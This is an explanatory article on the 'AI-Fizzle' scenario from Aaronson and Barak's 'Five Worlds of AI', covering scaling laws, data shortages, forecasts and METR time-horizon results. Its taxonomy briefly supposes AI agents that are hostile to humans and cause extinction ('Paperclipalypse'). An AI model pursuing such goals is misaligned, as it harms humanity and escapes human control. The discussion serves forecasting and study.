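# AI-Fizzle: the stalled-progress scenario in Aaronson and Barak's "Five Worlds of AI"

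## The 2023 essay and the place of AI-Fizzle among its five worlds

AI-Fizzle is a scenario for the future of artificial intelligence in which progress stalls fairly soon and AI matters less than the industrial or computer revolution did. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak named the scenario in *Five Worlds of AI* in April 2023, along with four others, Futurama, AI-Dystopia, Singularia and Paperclipalypse. In an AI-Fizzle world, AI still takes over some jobs, helps with others and raises productivity. But Aaronson and Barak compare it to nuclear power, whose early promise remains mostly unrealized, and they think nobody would look back on the 21st century as the "century of AI."

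### Language models and the expectations of spring 2023

The essay appeared about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable large language model. A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. During training, an algorithm measures the error in the network's predictions and adjusts each number slightly to reduce it. As Barak explained in the comments under the essay, a network trained on this task also develops many other abilities, and people want those far more than the predictions themselves.

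Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk from early 2024, Aaronson recalled how odd it was that this worked. He said that nearly all the ideas needed for a machine that could converse already existed in 1999, and that what remained was mostly to spend heavily on computers and data. By his account, GPT-2 struggled with grade-school mathematics, GPT-3.5 could do most of that but struggled with undergraduate material, and GPT-4 could probably pass most undergraduate mathematics and science classes at top universities. The biggest differences between these models were in scale. The largest training runs have kept growing since, and likely passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities,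 Risks, and Safeguards*.

Expectations rose as the models improved. Microsoft researchers claimed in a 2023 paper that GPT-4 showed "sparks of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks), as Storm recounts in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Aaronson reported in the comments that some of his friends thought AI-Fizzle too unlikely to list. Given what five years of scaling had done and how much further computation could grow, they could not conceive of AI failing to become superhuman in basically every domain. He kept the scenario in because training data might run short.

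### Five worlds of complexity theory

The format comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem demands. At its center is the question whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in such a time. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, sketched five possible worlds, one for each way this question and its relatives in cryptography might come out:

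- Algorithmica: P equals NP, or near enough. Whatever solution a computer can check quickly, it can also find quickly.
- Heuristica: hard NP problems exist, but finding a hard one is itself a hard problem.
- Pessiland: hard problems are easy to produce, but nobody can produce a hard problem together with its answer.
- Minicrypt: one-way functions exist, meaning computations that are easy to do and hard to undo, but two strangers cannot agree on a secret over a public channel.
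- Cryptomania: two strangers can do exactly that, so public-key cryptography works.

To illustrate the worlds, Impagliazzo imagined a schoolteacher named Grouse who wants to humiliate his pupil, the future mathematician Gauss. In Algorithmica, Grouse has no chance. In Minicrypt, he can set a problem that only he can answer, and in Cryptomania, he can arrange for everyone in the class except Gauss to know the answer. Impagliazzo also wrote that in Algorithmica, a computer could learn any task that humans perform from examples of an expert's work.

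Barak had long liked Impagliazzo's paper. A 2004 post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, summarized it after he brought it up in a comment, and he helped organize a workshop on the five worlds in 2009. But he and Aaronson acknowledged the analogy's limits. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mathematical statements that are already true or false. According to lecture notes from MIT, we live in exactly one of them and do not yet know which, and Impagliazzo thought that, with some caveats, his five covered every possibility. Which AI world arrives depends not only on mathematical limits and computing power but also on discoveries, laws and social choices that nobody has made yet. Aaronson and Barak therefore treat their five as extreme cases, and they assign no probabilities to them. The real future could be a mixture or something outside the list, and humanity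 could move from one world to another over time.

### The decision tree

Aaronson and Barak arranged the five worlds in a decision tree. The first question is whether AI fizzles. If it does, the world is AI-Fizzle and the tree ends there. If it doesn't, the next question is whether civilization will recognizably continue, and the last is whether the outcome will be good. If civilization recognizably continues, the good outcome is Futurama and the bad one is AI-Dystopia. If it doesn't, the good outcome is Singularia and the bad one is Paperclipalypse, named after a thought experiment about an AI that wipes out humanity while making as many paperclips as possible.

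| World | What AI can do | Autonomy | Scale of change | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Progress stalls; in many fields AI may not be worth its cost | A tool, by implication | Below the industrial or computer revolution | Some gain and some lose, all within limits |
| Futurama | Many expert tasks at a small fraction of the cost, some at superhuman level | A tool | On a par with the industrial revolution | Humanity at large, including the poor |
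| AI-Dystopia | As in Futurama | A tool, often of governments and corporations | As in Futurama | A tiny elite |
| Singularia | Improves itself without human data, hardware or energy | Agents with their own goals, like a new species | Civilization changes beyond recognition | Humans, because the AIs are benevolent |
| Paperclipalypse | As in Singularia | Agents hostile or indifferent to humans | Human extinction | No human |

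AI-Fizzle is the only one of the five worlds without a better or worse counterpart. Aaronson and Barak did not ask whether a fizzle would be good, since they expected its effects to be modest in both directions. Futurama and AI-Dystopia share their technical assumptions but differ in who holds power and who benefits. They may even be the same future seen by different people, just as some people look at today's world and see billions lifted out of poverty while others see entrenched inequality.

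AI-Fizzle differs from Singularia and Paperclipalypse in how AI depends on resources. In 2023, each gain in capability required more data and computation. AI-Fizzle might follow if those requirements grew faster than the benefits. In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AI stops depending on resources provided by humans.

### Two yardsticks

Two criteria distinguish AI-Fizzle from its neighbors. First, AI "runs out of steam," and the result is a disappointment "relative to current expectations." Second, AI's effect has to stay below that of the industrial or computer revolution. Either criterion can be met without the other, although it was natural in 2023 to treat them as one.

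If AI changed the economy about as much as the internet did and then stopped improving, people who had expected superintelligence would be disappointed. But an effect of that size arguably belongs with the computer revolution, and therefore in Futurama or AI-Dystopia. Aaronson later described a fizzle of this kind in a 2024 talk. In it, language models would become better and better versions of GPT-4 but never stable autonomous agents, and they would still be "maybe as transformative as the Internet."

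In the opposite case, AI systems keep improving, but their impact falls short because firms are slow to adopt them or the rest of the economy cannot keep up. By the historical yardstick, this is AI-Fizzle for as long as the shortfall lasts. It is unclear whether such an AI has "run out of steam."

LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, keeps only the historical comparison. Its definition covers futures in which AI's overall effect remains smaller than that of either revolution and "transformative AI" is never created. This is tidier, but it replaces "fairly soon" with "never," which no observer could confirm at any given date. The historical comparison does help distinguish AI-Fizzle from the similar-sounding view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. There, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count even electricity and the internet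 as "normal," and an AI as important as those would not be a fizzle.

### Attempts to make the scenario measurable

Aaronson and Barak set no date or threshold for their five worlds, so Metaculus had to choose a deadline, January 1, 2050, for its forecasting question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). In 2023, a commenter from Metaculus had proposed to get around the vagueness by having a small panel, including Aaronson and Barak, vote at an agreed time on which world had come about. Forecasters would then predict the panel's vote. Aaronson declined, and Barak replied that he did not have high hopes for Metaculus if civilization did not continue in recognizable form.

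Barak then suggested a measure that needs no jury, namely changes in gross domestic product (GDP). He linked to a plot of the derivative of the logarithm of world GDP. If Y(t) is the world's output at time t, then

d(ln Y)/dt = (dY/dt) / Y,

which is simply the growth rate, the yearly increase as a share of the total. A plot of this quantity shows when the economy changed its pace, which a plot of output alone tends to hide. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), a later post on Barak's blog, opens with a quotation that gives an idea of the largest such change. For nearly all of human history almost everyone lived on the modern equivalent of $400 to $600 a year. Then, a couple of centuries ago, income per person in the West began to grow by about three quarters of a percent annually. That sounds like little, but it doubles incomes in roughly 93 years.

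By this measure, AI-Fizzle would be a future in which the growth rate hardly changes. An increase comparable to that of the industrial revolution would point to Futurama or AI-Dystopia, and a far sharper break to Singularia or Paperclipalypse. Barak gave no cut-off values. He paired the worlds this way himself, so his measure covers the first two questions of the tree but not whether the outcome is good.

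A more serious difficulty is that GDP measures AI's economic effect, not its capability. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) illustrates this with the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, partly inspired by the brittle seals that caused the Challenger space shuttle disaster. In that model, the slowest or most fragile part of a complicated process limits the speed of the whole. If economies work like this, the steps AI cannot speed up will limit growth, however fast AI advances. Judged by GDP alone, such a world would count as AI-Fizzle even though its AI had never stalled.

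A commenter named Sam asked which world the present resembled, when software could pass a physics course but robots could not pick strawberries as humans can. Aaronson found this hard to answer because the categories describe the difference between the current world and a hypothetical future one. He supposed that the world of 2023 was, by definition, closest to AI-Fizzle. He added that it was closer to Futurama or AI-Dystopia, depending on one's politics, if the pace of progress mattered most.

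A stall today would freeze AI at a much higher level than a stall in 2023, which would have frozen it at the level of GPT-4. Aaronson's view of the present has also changed a lot. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) holds that the Singularity "has already started."

### Outcomes, worlds and a continuum

The commenter Daniel Paleka objected to the whole scheme because, in his view, it sorts outcomes rather than the worlds that lead to them. Aaronson and Barak take many possible worlds, group them by how things turn out, and name each group after a typical member. Two worlds that differ in one decision by one person might end up in different groups, but the groups look distinct because their typical members are so different. Paleka concluded that the classification offers no information anyone could act on.

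AI-Fizzle partly supports his point. Aaronson and Barak allow that AI might fizzle "by political fiat" or because its costs outrun its usefulness. A change of government could restart progress in the first case but not the second, so someone who knows only that AI will fizzle doesn't know which to prepare for. By contrast, another commenter, NoGo, saw AI-Fizzle as the best-behaved of the five worlds because it depends more than the others on what the technology can achieve and less on politics and society. That is probably true of a fizzle with technical causes.

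In reply to a different commenter, Aaronson described the worlds as points on a continuum, where a sufficiently extreme Futurama is effectively Singularia and a sufficiently extreme AI-Dystopia is effectively Paperclipalypse. By the same reasoning, a weak Futurama must blend into AI-Fizzle. The commenter was unpersuaded, writing that an extreme dystopia and extinction may look much alike to the powerless but take quite different measures to prevent.

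A reader called Malcolm S drew the continuum as a grid, with the amount of change on one axis and its goodness on the other. He put AI-Fizzle at the origin, with no change at all, which is a harsher view than the essay's, where AI still has "a significant impact on the world." His main complaint was that no world filled the spot for enormous change that is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Another reader, jonathan, wanted to replace the separate outcomes with phases of low, medium and high capability, which he thought humanity would pass through in turn unless people decided to stop. If current methods failed, researchers would try others, so in his account AI-Fizzle is a pause of unknown length. Aaronson and Barak had left room for this by allowing for movement between worlds, though they did not say how long a stall must last to count as AI-Fizzle.

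### Regulation

Aaronson and Barak argue that the practical effect of AI regulation depends on which world one expects, and that in AI-Fizzle it is "not terribly important." If AI can do only limited harm and limited good, there is little for regulation to prevent or steer. In Futurama, regulation would have important uses, such as keeping power from concentrating in a few companies or governments and perhaps testing AI systems before mass deployment, as regulators do with drugs. Regulation would be superfluous in Singularia, and all but the most draconian rules might be futile against Paperclipalypse.

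A commenter named Tyson disputed the part about AI-Fizzle on two grounds. He wrote that existing AI was already powerful enough to lead to dystopia or cataclysm. "Cataclysm" was a strong word for the systems of 2023, but deepfakes and automated misinformation can do damage without any further progress. His second, more fundamental argument was that even if everyone agreed a fizzle was coming, nobody could prove it would be permanent. Rules meant to prevent AI-Dystopia or Paperclipalypse would therefore matter just as much during a stall as before it, since a government could not tell during a slowdown whether progress would resume.

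## The reasons given in 2023 why AI progress might stall

In their essay, Aaronson and Barak gave two possible causes of AI-Fizzle, rising costs and political decisions. Aaronson added a third in the comments, a shortage of training data. A data shortage would lead to a capability stall, in which AI systems stop becoming substantially more capable. High costs or political opposition could do the same, but they could also lead to an impact shortfall, in which AI changes the economy and society less than expected, whether or not its abilities keep growing.

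### Costs that outrun the benefits

Aaronson and Barak imagined that AI's need for data and computation might rise so steeply with performance and reliability that humans would remain the better choice for most jobs. They gave no numbers, but earlier research on scaling offers some. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. With computation C spent in the most efficient way, the loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.05). To halve the loss, C has to grow by a factor of

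2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,050,000.

In one of the 2020 graphs, a millionfold increase in computation brought the loss down from 6 to 3. If the price of computation stayed the same, an increase of that size would turn a $1,000 training run into a $1 billion one. The philosopher Toby Ord later emphasized this ratio in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* and concluded that the returns to scaling were extremely poor.

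Reliability adds a separate problem. If an AI gets each step of a job right with probability p, and nobody corrects its mistakes, it completes n independent steps with probability p^n. Small differences in p matter a great deal on long jobs:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

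Real systems seem to behave somewhat like this. Ord later found that a simple model could explain why AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task.

Whether low reliability makes AI uneconomical depends largely on how much it costs to check its work. Suppose a person charges $100 for a 100-step job, an AI attempt costs $1, and checking an attempt costs $40. At 99% reliability per step, the AI needs 2.7 attempts on average, which cost about $112 in total, so the person is cheaper. At 99.9%, the total drops to about $45. If checking cost $20 instead, the AI would be cheaper than the person even at 99% reliability, with a total of about $57. Computation makes up less than 5% of the AI's total in each case.

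The argument about training computation is weaker than the millionfold figure suggests, because the exponent describes loss, not mistakes on a task. There is no good reason to assume that mistakes per step follow the same curve. If they did, going from 99% to 99.9% reliability would take 10^20 times the computation, and a fizzle would be close to certain. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide qualitative changes in ability, much as smooth economic growth does not reveal the inventions behind it.

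Part of the loss is also unavoidable, since nobody can predict every next word. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore writes the scaling law with a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α).

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain however much computation one added, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to the data. Suppose L∞ is 1.7 and a model's loss is 2.0. Lowering the loss to 1.85 takes about five times the computation if the 2020 exponent holds in that range. This reduces the total loss by only 7.5%, but it removes half of the loss above L∞. The exponent also varies between experiments, so the law describes only the range in which it was fitted and is a poor basis for predicting a stall many orders of magnitude away.

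Aaronson and Barak also suggested that humans might keep their jobs because they use less energy than AI. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is hard for an AI to match. But employers pay for a worker's time, not the brain's electricity, so an AI could use far more energy than a brain and still cost less than the worker's wage.

In some later cases, AI did cost more than people. Ord told 80,000 Hours, in *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model wrote as much text as the entire Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve a puzzle he thought a hired worker would solve for less than $5. A reply on LessWrong, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, accepted that such costs would probably hold back widespread use, but pointed out that a $100,000 query could be a bargain if it solved an open research problem. High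 costs may therefore limit AI to valuable work without making it unimportant.

### A shortage of training data

When a commenter asked how likely AI-Fizzle was, Aaronson answered that training data might be "a fundamental bottleneck." Developers were already training their models on nearly the whole public Internet. No matter how much computation they used, the models might only recombine ideas from that data and never discover revolutionary new science unless researchers switched to a new paradigm.

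This answer combines the claim that developers will run out of text with the claim that a model trained to predict human text cannot get far beyond what humans have written. If the second claim is true, more text of the same kind would not help.

Aaronson offered some evidence against his own argument. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, he saw clear signs that more computation could extract more qualitative "understanding" from the same amount of data. He thought this might soon reach a ceiling, but nobody knew where it was. Another commenter, Eduardo Uchoa, considered it reckless to bet on a fizzle, since the human brain became capable of general intelligence with very little training data and under severe biological constraints. That is a good argument against a universal data limit, but it does not show that language models can learn as efficiently as brains.

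The claim about running out of text is easier to measure. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study from the research group Epoch, estimated when training datasets would grow as large as the supply of text. Their method had three steps:

- They projected the size of future datasets in two ways. One continued the historical trend, in which language datasets grew by more than 50% a year. The other started from forecasts of available computation and assumed that the best dataset size grows with its square root.
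- They estimated the stock of text. For all language data, they arrived at between 70 trillion and 70,000 trillion words, growing by about 7% a year. For high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages, the range was 4.6 to 17 trillion words, growing by 4–5% a year.
- They calculated the probability that the datasets would catch up with the stock in each year.

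They concluded that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Their central estimate for high-quality text was 9 trillion words, about four and a half times the largest dataset of October 2022. Datasets were doubling about every 16 months, and at that pace the largest would reach 9 trillion words in just under three years, which roughly explains the first date.

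Using all of that text would not have helped much by itself. When data was the limiting factor, the loss in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments fell in proportion to D^(−0.095), where D is the number of tokens. By that formula, four and a half times the data lowers the loss by only about 13%, and halving the loss takes about 1,500 times the data.

This was the version of the study available when Aaronson wrote his comment, and it supported his worry. But Villalobos and colleagues assumed in their forecast that current trends would continue. Models might learn to use data more efficiently, developers might get better at separating good text from bad, and synthetic data (data generated by AI systems) might make the supply practically infinite.

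In a 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues moved the median date for using up public human text to 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. They examined several ways around the limit. Ten million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Using private messages and closed social media platforms would gravely violate privacy, and would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half because datasets were growing so fast. Synthetic data looked more promising in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the results. AlphaZero learned from games it played against itself. In other fields the evidence was mixed, and models trained repeatedly on their own output could become more uniform and less realistic.

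Their revised conclusion was that AI developers would probably overcome the shortage. Self-generated data also weakens Aaronson's more fundamental claim, since a system that tests its own attempts at a proof can learn something no human has put on the Internet. Barak later rejected the idea of a data wall. The shortage is still a standard part of stall scenarios. In one scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, models use up the good data, synthetic data proves costly and ineffective, and agents keep losing track during long tasks.

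### Nuclear power and nuclear fusion

The comparison with nuclear power in "Five Worlds of AI" suggests that AI could work and still disappoint. In 1954, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter." Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17.5% in 1996 and has since fallen to about 9%. Reactors generate roughly as much electricity as in the mid-2000s, but total demand has grown.

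Aaronson and Barak noted that many people blame nuclear power's stalled growth mainly on social and political causes. Politics did stop some reactors that were ready to run. Austria completed a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, but voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum and it never opened. Germany shut down its last three reactors in April 2023.

Elsewhere, cost was a problem even with political support. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in the US state of Georgia received federal loan guarantees, but cost more than twice the original estimate of about $14 billion and started up about seven years late. The two causes are hard to separate, because safety rules and lawsuits can lengthen construction, and each year of delay adds interest costs.

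The comparison fits AI poorly on cost. Reactors in the United States became more expensive to build, while computation has become much cheaper over the decades. A developer who finds a model too expensive to run today can reasonably expect it to cost less in a few years.

The political side of the comparison with nuclear power applies better to AI, but only in part. Data centers are large, visible and use a lot of power, so local opponents can block them much as they blocked reactors. But a company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another, and a trained model is easy to copy. A ban on new training would also leave existing models in use, whereas closing a reactor ends its output. Aaronson and Barak observed that, unlike nuclear weapons, advanced AI might require no exotic materials, which would make a ban harder to enforce.

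In the comments, Barak expected politicians to speed up AI where it helped their economies compete and to stop it where it threatened jobs or entrenched interests. This would be more likely to limit AI's impact in protected occupations than to stall its capabilities in general.

The essay also compares AI with nuclear fusion. Conventional nuclear power produces useful electricity but is hard to expand, whereas fusion has yet to supply any commercial electricity. In December 2022, the US National Ignition Facility got 3.15 megajoules of energy out of a fusion target after its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to it. This was a scientific milestone, but the lasers had drawn around 300 megajoules from the grid. Aaronson and Barak suggested that AI might similarly produce impressive demonstrations while a system worth dramatically more than it costs to build and run "might always remain a couple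 of decades in the future."

### Constantin's case for missing abilities

The commenter Daniel Reeves wrote that Sarah Constantin's April 2023 post *Why I am not an AI doomer* had convinced him AI-Fizzle was more likely than it seemed, at least in the short term. Constantin was arguing against the idea that AI would soon kill everyone, but her reasons also suggest that progress might stall. She expected AI that acts as an independent agent to be more than ten years away, because she thought research at the time was not on course to produce three abilities such AI would need.

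- **A world model.** An agent needs an internal picture of the world, and not just knowledge of which words go together.
- **Causal reasoning.** To choose an action, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took that action. Observation alone often cannot reveal this, and she expected little investment in robots that could learn by intervening in the world.
- **Goals that survive a change of concepts.** A chess program trained on one way of representing the board generally cannot transfer its knowledge to another. An agent must be able to revise its whole picture of the world and still pursue the same goal.

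Constantin's argument is more fundamental than the arguments from cost and data. If it was right, more computation and text would produce a better language model but not an agent.

Readers on LessWrong replied that video games already let AI systems act and observe the consequences, at little expense. One pointed out that developers could connect a chess program to a vision model, though another objected that this only joins two systems without teaching either to change its concepts. Another reply was that investment would grow so much over the next decade that top researchers would tackle whatever was missing.

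Constantin came to agree with much of this. In *Rethinking AI*, she withdrew the argument and wrote that the industry would "sooner-or-later" create minds as fully intelligent as ours. She had assumed that nobody would pay for expensive AI-trained robots, but then the robotics company Figure AI raised $675 million. She had also cited nuclear power as proof that people often fail to build what is possible and valuable. Now she thought difficulty and expense could not permanently block something lucrative enough, "absent prohibition by force." She still believed that mastering the physical world requires physical experiments, and that the models of the time lacked real agency.

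### How a stall could last

Constantin's change of mind supports the objection from jonathan, who argued that researchers who get stuck with one method will try another and saw no reason to expect a fundamental obstacle that would defeat every method. The objection applies to each of the technical causes, because researchers have an incentive to find ways to learn from less text when text is scarce and to lower costs when they are high.

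The argument that researchers would find a way around an obstacle is weaker when the obstacle is a political ban, because governments can also punish the search for alternatives. But the ban would have to cover every country able to build advanced AI and last through changes of government in all of them.

A stall could also prolong itself, because investors who were disappointed enough in AI might stop funding research into other methods. AI research went through such funding "winters" in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s. Both ended, but they delayed research by years. A new winter would do the most damage if the next method needed large, expensive experiments before it showed any promise.

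AI-Fizzle does not require a permanent stall. Aaronson and Barak were writing about the 21st century, so a delay of several decades might be enough. A technical stall could last that long if the next method depended on an idea that nobody knew how to look for, or if every alternative was just as expensive. A pause of three or four years while developers switched methods would not qualify.

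## 2024 and 2025: forecasts, fears of a plateau and the authors' own updates

In his February 2024 talk, Aaronson described a fizzle that people could check for within a few years. In that scenario, new models would seem like "better and better GPT-4's," and nobody would turn them into stable autonomous agents.

Autonomous agents are the better test, because it is easier to find out whether an AI system can work unsupervised for an hour, a day or a week than to settle whether a new model differs from GPT-4 in kind or only in degree.

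In the 2024 version, even this "ultra-conservative scenario" might match the effect of the Internet, a larger impact than Aaronson and Barak's earlier comparison with nuclear power suggested. Aaronson also worried less about resources. He expected computation and public training data each to have a few more orders of magnitude left, and better algorithms to make both go further. By the estimates of Villalobos and colleagues, that much data was left only if one counted low-quality text.

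### The Olympiad bet

GPT-4 still struggled with the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Aaronson had bet his friend Ernie Davis $100 that an AI would win gold there by 2026. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Davis once came sixth in the US Math Olympiad and narrowly missed the international competition.

The bet reflected a broader thesis of Aaronson's. He predicted that within years, AI built on current methods would match or beat the best humans at any contest with objective rules, provided that the AI could study enough examples of play and that the contest wasn't designed to tell humans from machines.

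In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's model had reached gold at the Olympiad. It solved five of the six problems, and the Olympiad's coordinators gave it 35 of 42 points. A year earlier, the company's systems had scored 28 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 model read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit of 4.5 hours. OpenAI announced that its model had also solved five problems, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. Both medals were unofficial, but the models reached the milestone Aaronson had named before his deadline.

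It is less clear how much this counted against a fizzle. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. The July 2025 result was therefore not a sudden jump, though it was still a large change from the GPT-4 of seventeen months earlier. But Aaronson's thesis covers only objective contests, and it could be true even if AI won every competition and remained of little use for work that nobody can score.

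### Odds on the five worlds

Metaculus opened its question on the five worlds on January 22, 2024, shortly before the talk. By mid-2025, 230 people had made forecasts, and together they rated AI-Fizzle the least likely of the five. The odds had hardly changed since there were 220 forecasters. When there were 245, Metaculus listed only the three leading worlds, which left 25.5% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse combined.

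| World | 220 forecasters | 230 forecasters | 245 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 12% | 11.8% | 25.5% with Paperclipalypse |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 27.1% | 29.9% |
| AI-Dystopia | 22.9% | 24.7% | 26.3% |
| Singularia | 19.9% | 20% | 18.3% |
| Paperclipalypse | 18.1% | 16.5% | 25.5% with AI-Fizzle |

Odds on such loosely defined outcomes depend partly on how people interpret the labels. Someone who expects AI to stall after an Internet-sized effect could choose AI-Fizzle based on the 2024 talk or Futurama based on the 2023 essay. If enough forecasters switched readings, the odds would move without anyone changing their mind about AI. The five figures also have to add up to 100%, although Aaronson and Barak allowed for mixtures and for futures outside their list. The question does not resolve until 2050, so forecasters get no feedback for decades.

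On another question, Metaculus forecasters in October 2026 put the chance that humans would be extinct five years after the arrival of AGI at 1%, far below the 16.5% for Paperclipalypse. Different people answered the two questions, and extinction could also come later than five years after AGI. Still, some forecasters probably treated Paperclipalypse as a name for very bad outcomes in general. The 11.8% for AI-Fizzle is decent evidence that few of these forecasters expected a fizzle, but not that its probability is close to one in eight.

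### Why progress seemed to flatten in 2025

Expectations were very high at the start of 2025 because of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. The model also reasons at length before it answers.

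By the end of the year, optimism about AI progress had faded. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, gave several technical reasons. People in the industry had hoped that training on checkable problems would also make models better at messier work, where success is hard to judge. They had some reason to hope so, because training models to follow instructions had carried over to almost everything users asked for. But the reasoning models became much better at mathematics and code without becoming able to book a flight or organize an event.

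Much of the improvement also looked hard to repeat. Drawing on Ord's analyses, Wiblin attributed more than two-thirds of it to longer thinking time. Going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but the world did not have enough chips for ten or a hundred minutes on ordinary questions. More reinforcement learning also took a lot of computation, because a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then learn only whether the final answer was right, not which step made the difference. Ord estimated that this kind of training might use computation a millionth as efficiently as learning to predict the next word.

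After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many commentators in the media and academia saw it as a massive failure and a sign that progress had more or less stopped. Wiblin of 80,000 Hours called this view "clearly completely misguided." He cited the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By that measure, the best available model had improved twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and GPT-5 lay in the middle of the faster trend. Longer thinking time may explain much of the acceleration, so the index doesn't show whether the pace would last, but it does show that progress had not already stopped.

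Wiblin was not confident in the pessimistic argument either, because AI companies had repeatedly scaled up one thing until returns diminished and then found another to scale up. He saw a more serious obstacle between 2028 and 2032. Until then, the industry could grow by drawing chips, electricity and skilled staff away from other uses. After that, little would be left to draw on, and a single training run might cost $1 trillion or more. This is the 2023 argument about costs with dates added, though Wiblin expected progress to slow after 2032 rather than stop.

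Forecasts at the time pointed to a delay rather than a fizzle. During 2025, Metaculus's estimated date for the first general AI system moved from July 2031 to November 2033. By October 2026, the estimate was earlier again, at November 2030.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known evidence against a plateau came from METR, a nonprofit research organization in Berkeley. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%.

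They collected 170 tasks. In one of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, the model has to pick out a certain type of file from four names. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. Professionals with about five years' experience on average spent 2,529 hours on the tasks, and the researchers estimated the times for the few that nobody had attempted. They then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

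p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time a person needs. If t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The other fitted number, β, determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Over that period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. If that trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month around mid-2029. A capability stall would flatten the trend, but o3 was above the trend line.

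A success rate of 50% is too low for most jobs, and the horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 26 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.83 (with natural logarithms). If the curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5's horizon would be about four minutes at 95% and about half a minute at 99%. Kwa and colleagues did not have enough data to measure success rates that high with confidence, so these estimates only illustrate how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

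But the 80% horizon was doubling just as fast, every 204 days. Ord observed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that AI could therefore do tasks with 80% reliability 14 months after it could do them with 50%. On this evidence, unreliability delays the use of AI by a year or two but does not permanently limit it.

It is less clear whether the trend extends beyond benchmarks. A computer could score every task, which is rare in real jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness," such as novelty or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the others, so there was no sign that weak transfer from checkable to messy work slowed progress. The human times are also less reliable than they look. On some real programming problems at METR, outside contractors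 took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

A later reanalysis makes part of the growth less impressive. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult METR's tasks were for AI and compared this with how long they took people. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend. But GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so some of the apparent progress just after GPT-4 required little improvement in ability. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes is also in this range, so a small change in ability could change it a lot.

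### GPT-5 and a proof about QMA

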